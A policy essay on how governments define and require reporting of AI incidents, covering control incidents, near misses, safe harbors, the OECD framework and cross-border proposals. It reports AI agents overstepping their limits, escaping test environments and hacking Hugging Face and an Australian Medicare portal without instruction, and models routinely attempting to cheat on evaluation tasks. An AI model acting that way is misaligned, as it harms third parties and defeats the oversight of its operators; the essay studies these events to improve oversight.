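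**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The breach began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as they know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company.

They find **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest criterion to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in capability make a model more dangerous to some degree. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it.

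California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, responded that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have fitted the event better because it did not require deception, but its test of increased risk would have kept a version of the most difficult requirement.

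Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company often can't tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether the risk of a catastrophe has risen, until somebody investigates. They think a report should help to start that investigation, so the law should not require the company to answer these questions before it reports.

### Control incidents

US federal agencies avoided this problem in October 2026 by leaving harm out of their definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most other documents use "AI". It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or ensure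 human oversight. Those limits can be explicit or implicit. The actions can happen during development, evaluation or use, and they "may or may not affect an external party".

The breach plainly fits. It would have been a control incident even if the agents had reached the internet and then done nothing there.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. This refers to an earlier stage than "near miss" usually does. If an agent probes its test environment for a way out and fails to escape, that could be a control near miss. If it escapes but harms nobody, most people would call that a near miss, but under the guidance it is already an incident.

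The definition also covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes voice-cloning scams, agents that follow commands an attacker has hidden in a web page, and biased hiring tools that do exactly what their operators set them to do. But control incidents need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized movements of physical machinery.

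The guidance has three voluntary practices for reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

### The case for counting near misses

Supporters of a wider reporting duty think that reports should reveal a risk before it causes serious harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies have to report only deaths and enormous losses, governments will mostly be told about events they already know about.

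In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made the same mistake and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that engineers at the company that made both reactors had understood the danger after Davis-Besse, but that no clear warning had reached the other plants.

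*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) builds on US rules for such industries, specifically civil aviation, nuclear power and life-science research that others could misuse. Under its proposal, AI developers would define which events count as incidents, promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, and then strengthen their defenses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that summarizes the plan on its site, gives the deadline for notification as 24 hours. The older industries show that companies can operate under such duties. They are weaker evidence of how many accidents reporting prevents, because planes and reactors became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

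Recent experience with voluntary disclosure also supports making disclosure mandatory. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and sent the news to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

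GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

- Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible.
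- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Pilot safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

For an event like the Hugging Face breach, the second of these may matter more than the first, because the agents did cause harm, but during an internal test. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which had to announce an attack without being able to name its source. Davis-Besse especially supports the last, because people inside the industry knew about the near miss but the information did not spread.

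### The costs of a wider duty

The most obvious drawback of counting events in which nobody was hurt is over-reporting, which BSA already feared under the EU's rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. If each attempt were a reportable near miss, a developer that runs thousands of agents might have to file reports constantly. Apollo Research compares the problem to a company's handling of cyberattacks. If the company defines an attack too narrowly, it misses some attacks. If the definition is too broad, it wastes the security team's time, and if it is too complicated, the company loses time deciding whether an event counts.

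Arnold and Llerena say that only a small number of severe incidents need an immediate response. For many others, possibly including the Hugging Face breach, a company could send a short notice and a fuller account later, or cover the incident in a periodic report. The two would choose which events to report by how much a government could learn from them. Examples include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. This would filter out most routine cheating, although "unexpected" leaves companies a lot of discretion. Arnold and Llerena accept that regulators would need the power to refine the list.

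Companies also worry, reasonably, that a report will be used against them. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and now faces a possible formal investigation. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, because regulators can still act on the facts in it.

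A safe harbor would offer more protection. US aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported promptly. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar exceptions, or a company could avoid penalties for a reckless test by reporting it quickly.

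The third problem is that a company that has to report whatever its risk assessments uncover has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company can't avoid the duty by not looking. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. Anonymous totals work well for learning how often agents try to escape, but less well for serious events, because an investigator can't question a company without knowing which one it is. They would therefore conflict with GovAI's call for independent investigations.

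### Three channels with different thresholds

These arguments are partly about what a single legal threshold should be, and a country need not have only one. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), drawing on health care, transport and cybersecurity. It has three channels:

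- **Mandatory:** organizations must report certain incidents that regulations specify, usually to a government agency.
- **Voluntary:** individuals and groups may report other events, with encouragement and clear guidelines.
- **Citizen:** members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they find.

The mandatory channel can have a high threshold, which limits the burden on companies, while the other two can cover near misses and minor harms. Outsiders would have somewhere to send a discovery like the RubyGems one. But outsiders are least likely to see near misses inside a company, so in practice the voluntary channel would depend on the company or an employee willing to report them.

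In a follow-up, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), Dixon and Frase set out what each report should record:

- the type of event, including whether it was an incident or a near miss
- the kind of harm and its severity
- technical data about the AI system
- the people and organizations affected
- the context and circumstances

The existing state laws require far less information, little more than a date and a brief summary according to Arnold and Llerena. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behavior before. Most of these questions fall under technical data or context. A regulator with that information could judge how worrying the event was even if the entry for harm was nearly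 empty.

### The proposal for the UK

The UK had no general law on AI when it took up the question. In *AI incident reporting: Addressing a gap in the UK's regulation of AI* (2024), Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the government's technology department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Regulators collect some reports in their own sectors, as the medicines regulator does for medical devices, but they may receive no report of an incident that falls outside every sector, such as an escaped agent hacking a model-sharing site.

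Shane wanted the department to learn about four kinds of incident in particular: failures of highly capable general-purpose models, harm from the government's use of AI in public services, malicious use such as disinformation campaigns, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. He expected the reports to show how AI causes harm in practice, help coordinate the response to major incidents and give early warning of larger ones.

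He made three modest recommendations. The government should first set up a system for reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending its standard for publishing details of the algorithms it uses. It should also ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. These steps would not have required a new duty on companies at the outset. That avoids most of the objections above, but it leaves the government dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

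Little seems to have come of it. A new UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. A year later, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* listed only China and the EU as requiring incident reporting for general-purpose AI, and the UK still appears to have no such requirement.

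## Should countries agree on one definition?

Countries could agree on at least three things about AI incidents:

- the meaning of the term, or which events count as AI incidents at all
- the threshold for mandatory reporting, or which of those events a company must tell a government about
- the fields of a report, or what information the reporter has to give

Countries can agree on a definition, a reporting requirement or a reporting form without agreeing on the other two. Two countries could both count near misses as AI incidents while only one requires companies to report them. Or they could keep separate definitions but use the same form, so that each could sort the other's reports by its own rules. This would be a kind of interoperability. The OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview of its work on the subject, states the aim of making reporting "consistent and interoperable globally".

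People tend to argue for or against "one definition", but most of their arguments bear on only one or two of these three things.

### Spotting repeated failures

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that governments could use common reports to learn from harms in other countries and prevent similar ones at home. Suppose a company sells the same faulty triage tool to hospitals in 20 countries, and each country's regulator receives one report about it. No regulator has much reason to suspect the tool. If all 20 reports name the product, the version and the fault, anyone who can search them together will quickly see the pattern.

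This is a strong argument for common reporting fields. Countries could use the same fields without agreeing on a threshold for reporting, although a country that requires reports only after deaths would have few to contribute.

To compare national totals, countries would need to define "AI incident" the same way and use the same rule for when many harms count as one event. Even then, one country might have more reports than another because its companies are more diligent about reporting, so comparable counts are a fairly weak reason to adopt one definition.

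According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann said that international consistency reduces fragmentation, and he named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI.

### Events that cross borders

An AI agent can cause harm in a country where its developer has no office and no regulator. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs such a case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. An internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data,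 though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

The news travelled slowly:

- **June 19, 2026:** The agent breaches the portal.
- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
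- **September 11:** The agency's staff notice the email.
- **September 15:** They confirm the vulnerability.
- **About September 19:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

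It is less clear that a shared definition would have helped. The prime minister's office heard of the breach roughly 92 days after it happened, and about 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, or later, so they would not have shortened those first 54 days.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. It later apologized and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have removed most of this delay, but only if the reporting threshold covered the breach. New York's probably wouldn't have, because nobody was injured. A New York report would also have gone to an office in New York, and would have reached Canberra only if the two governments had an arrangement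 for passing it on.

The last nine days are the best evidence for shared terms. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated it as one, warning colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". If both sides had used a category for AI agents that break into systems without being told to, somebody might have alerted the prime minister's office sooner. Having a named contact in each government, with a phone number, might have worked just as well.

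### The cost of reporting everything several times

A company that operates in many countries may have to assess the same event under many laws and then describe it on many forms. AFME, an association of financial firms, raised this problem within the EU when it asked for a "report once" rule. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their systems before building them, because aligning them afterwards would be "costly and inefficient".

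Common fields would save companies some writing, but a common threshold would probably save them more work. The hard part in the first few days is often deciding whether an event qualifies, and a company subject to ten thresholds has to make that decision ten times. This argument therefore supports a common threshold, which is the hardest of the three to agree on.

### What happened with cyberattacks

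Governments have tried to unify cyber incident reporting, with mixed results. In the US, banks must tell their regulators about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that it happened. Listed companies must disclose an incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. Health-care providers have up to 60 days to report a breach of patient data. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in force across 22 federal agencies.

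The department tried to harmonize the definition of a reportable incident, the deadlines and the form all at once by recommending a model for each. But the agencies kept their own legal mandates and could decline to follow the models. Congress had also passed a law in 2022 to create a general duty to report attacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours, but the agency responsible missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

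International financial regulators made more progress with a narrower goal. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates among the major economies, published a common cyber vocabulary in 2018 and a common reporting format in April 2025. Each national authority still decides which incidents banks must report and how soon. In November 2025, the European Commission similarly proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws, which would leave the separate legal duties in place.

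The vocabulary and the forms have thus become more similar, but the thresholds mostly still differ. Most countries have not yet written their rules for AI, which makes those rules easier to align. But governments don't yet agree on what an AI incident is, whereas they broadly agree on what a hacked computer is.

### Different laws have different purposes

The main argument against a single definition is that governments collect reports for different reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems on seven dimensions, including the policy goal, the type of incident and how far a risk must have materialized. If the goal differs, the best threshold usually will too. The EU wants to catch unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights. California, New York and Illinois are mainly worried about catastrophes. Some US proposals treat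 incidents as a national security issue, so they emphasize dangerous capabilities and secure reporting.

China's rules are further from all of these. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14). A provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The prohibited content in Article 4 includes incitement to subvert state power and damage to national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The measures set no minimum level of harm for these reports.

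A second set of Chinese rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force on November 1, 2025, covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, and most other network operators have four. An incident can reach that grade if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The grade also depends on how widely illegal content spreads from a hacked government or news site. These rules could cover an AI agent's attack on a Chinese company, but they would apply because of the damage to the network, whether or not AI was involved.

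Suppose a chatbot writes a satirical poem about a country's leader, which that country's law forbids. In China the provider may have to report the poem, whereas in the EU it is almost certainly not an AI incident. An EU order to suppress it might even violate somebody's rights. No wording can reconcile these positions. The OECD's definition partly avoids the problem by including breaches of "applicable law" that protects certain rights, but the same words then cover different events in different countries.

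Perset and colleagues reply that countries can report in the same way and still respond according to their own policies. They expect to learn from the variation, which would show how different countries perceive incidents. Their argument is persuasive for the fields of a report, since a European official could filter out reports about forbidden speech if each one stated the kind of harm. The argument is less persuasive for the meaning of "AI incident", and barely persuasive for the threshold, which determines what companies have to report.

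### The narrowest threshold may win

If every government must consent to a rule, they may agree only on what the least willing government will accept. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties mainly because the treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway.

Among US states, for example, New York dropped its broader original test to match California's. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states now share, so most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 fall below the common threshold.

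One reply is to treat any international threshold as a minimum and let countries set stricter ones. That would protect states with stricter laws, but companies would again have to check each country's threshold, so much of the saving would disappear. Supporters of a common threshold therefore have to decide how much of that saving to give up so that countries can keep stricter laws.

### Agreeing too early

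Another worry is that governments will commit to a definition before they understand the problem. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in 1980 that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, change has become expensive. Perset and colleagues conclude that countries should align now because late changes are expensive. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, would rather run a trial before anyone considers a wider framework.

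Events since 2024 support Wong on the meaning of the term. The OECD's 2024 definitions grade events by harm and have no separate term for an agent that defies its operator's limits. By October 2026, US agencies needed such a term and had introduced "control incident". A treaty based on the older terms might have taken years to amend. But Perset and colleagues have the better argument about the fields of a report, because a government can ignore a field it doesn't need but can't easily recover information that nobody recorded.

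### Secrecy

Governments may also refuse to share their most important reports, whatever definition they use. A report about an agent that broke into a military network would reveal a weakness in that network, and others might learn a new hacking technique from a report about it. Advocates of sharing accept the need for exceptions. Wong said any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Perset and colleagues want sharing "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws". Governments could withhold a lot under either exception.

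Political concerns may also hold back reports. The documents in the Medicare case show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

The usual answer is to share a warning but withhold the details. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. A warning that agents are exploiting a certain kind of portal could have helped other governments even without the name of the agency or the files. This objection is about trust, and the case for common terms and fields largely stands, since two governments that decide to exchange a warning still have to understand it.

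### The attempts so far

| Attempt | Meaning of the term | Reporting threshold | Fields of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework (2025) | The OECD's own terms | Left to each country | 29, of which seven are mandatory |
| EU alignment with the OECD | Similar list of harms | The EU's own | A stated aim |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | A few basics |
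| Singapore's proposed pilot | Categories still to be agreed | None, as it is voluntary | Still to be agreed |
| US-China channel | Apparently none | Apparently none | Apparently none |

The OECD's framework is the most detailed. The OECD collected 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the OECD added the other 19 to fill gaps. Three of the systems are the OECD's own and the fourth is the AI Incident Database, so a criterion could count as common without appearing anywhere outside the OECD.

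Only seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

Several of these cover questions that a definition would otherwise have to settle. For severity, the reporter can choose anything from a hazard to a disaster, so a near miss can be reported even though the OECD doesn't call it an incident. For the AI system's role, the choices include direct cause, contributing factor, human error and intentional misuse. A country whose definition excludes misuse could filter those reports out.

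More surprisingly, the optional criteria include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organization that developed or deployed it. A report on the Medicare breach could therefore be complete without mentioning OpenAI, Australia or June. This weakens the framework for its main purpose, because an analyst needs the system's name to find repeated failures and needs the date and place to avoid counting an event twice. One reason to leave these criteria optional is that a member of the public may not know which company built a system. But a developer always knows, and Perset and colleagues say that other reporting systems may make more criteria mandatory. National regulators would do well to require companies to report all four.

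Officials from the European Commission and two US government bodies were among the co-chairs of the expert group behind the framework, which gave the framework some standing in Europe and the United States, but China does not belong to the OECD. Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test the framework, and none seems to have made it a legal requirement. The OECD also planned to let anyone submit incidents to its own monitor in the same format.

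The European Commission said it was trying to align its draft guidance on serious incidents with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. The two lists of harms are already similar, though the EU's thresholds are higher. For now the alignment is mostly an intention, because the Commission's statement does not require companies to fill in the OECD's fields.

Governments can align their definitions quickly and without a treaty by copying another's terms, as the three US states did. But those states' laws create no general duty to tell other countries about incidents.

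**Singapore's proposal** is the newest. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission and 22 countries, including Singapore, backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, according to EconoTimes. Three days later, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said that countries could find common ground on incident reporting despite their different regulations, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026).

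Wong made this more concrete by proposing a pilot at a virtual meeting of leaders on October 28. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports. The pilot would include near misses and other events that existing laws don't require anyone to report. Wong compared it to aviation and said he wanted to "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence".

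His other reason was that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while the businesses and governments that use the models also run into failures. Reports from these users would be a useful check on what developers disclose, but might still miss a case like the Medicare breach, because Services Australia was a victim of OpenAI's agent, not a user of it. The pilot's categories would therefore need to include victims.

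Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and nobody has publicly committed to it yet. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, announced expert-level talks on AI safety but gave no timetable, and EconoTimes notes that they didn't say in their statement whether the pilot would go ahead. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies made a related pledge in Paris on November 9 to share warnings about serious incidents.

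**The US-China channel** has the least detail and may have the highest stakes. Axios reported that the US announced it in September 2026, together with a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The channel doesn't seem to have come with a shared definition of an incident. The two governments can talk in an emergency without one, but they may still want to agree on which events require a call. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That threshold was very narrow and covered something both sides feared. For AI, an obvious candidate would be an agent that has escaped its operator's control and is attacking systems in the other country. The governments could agree to report such an event without accepting each other's views on hiring tools or political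 speech.
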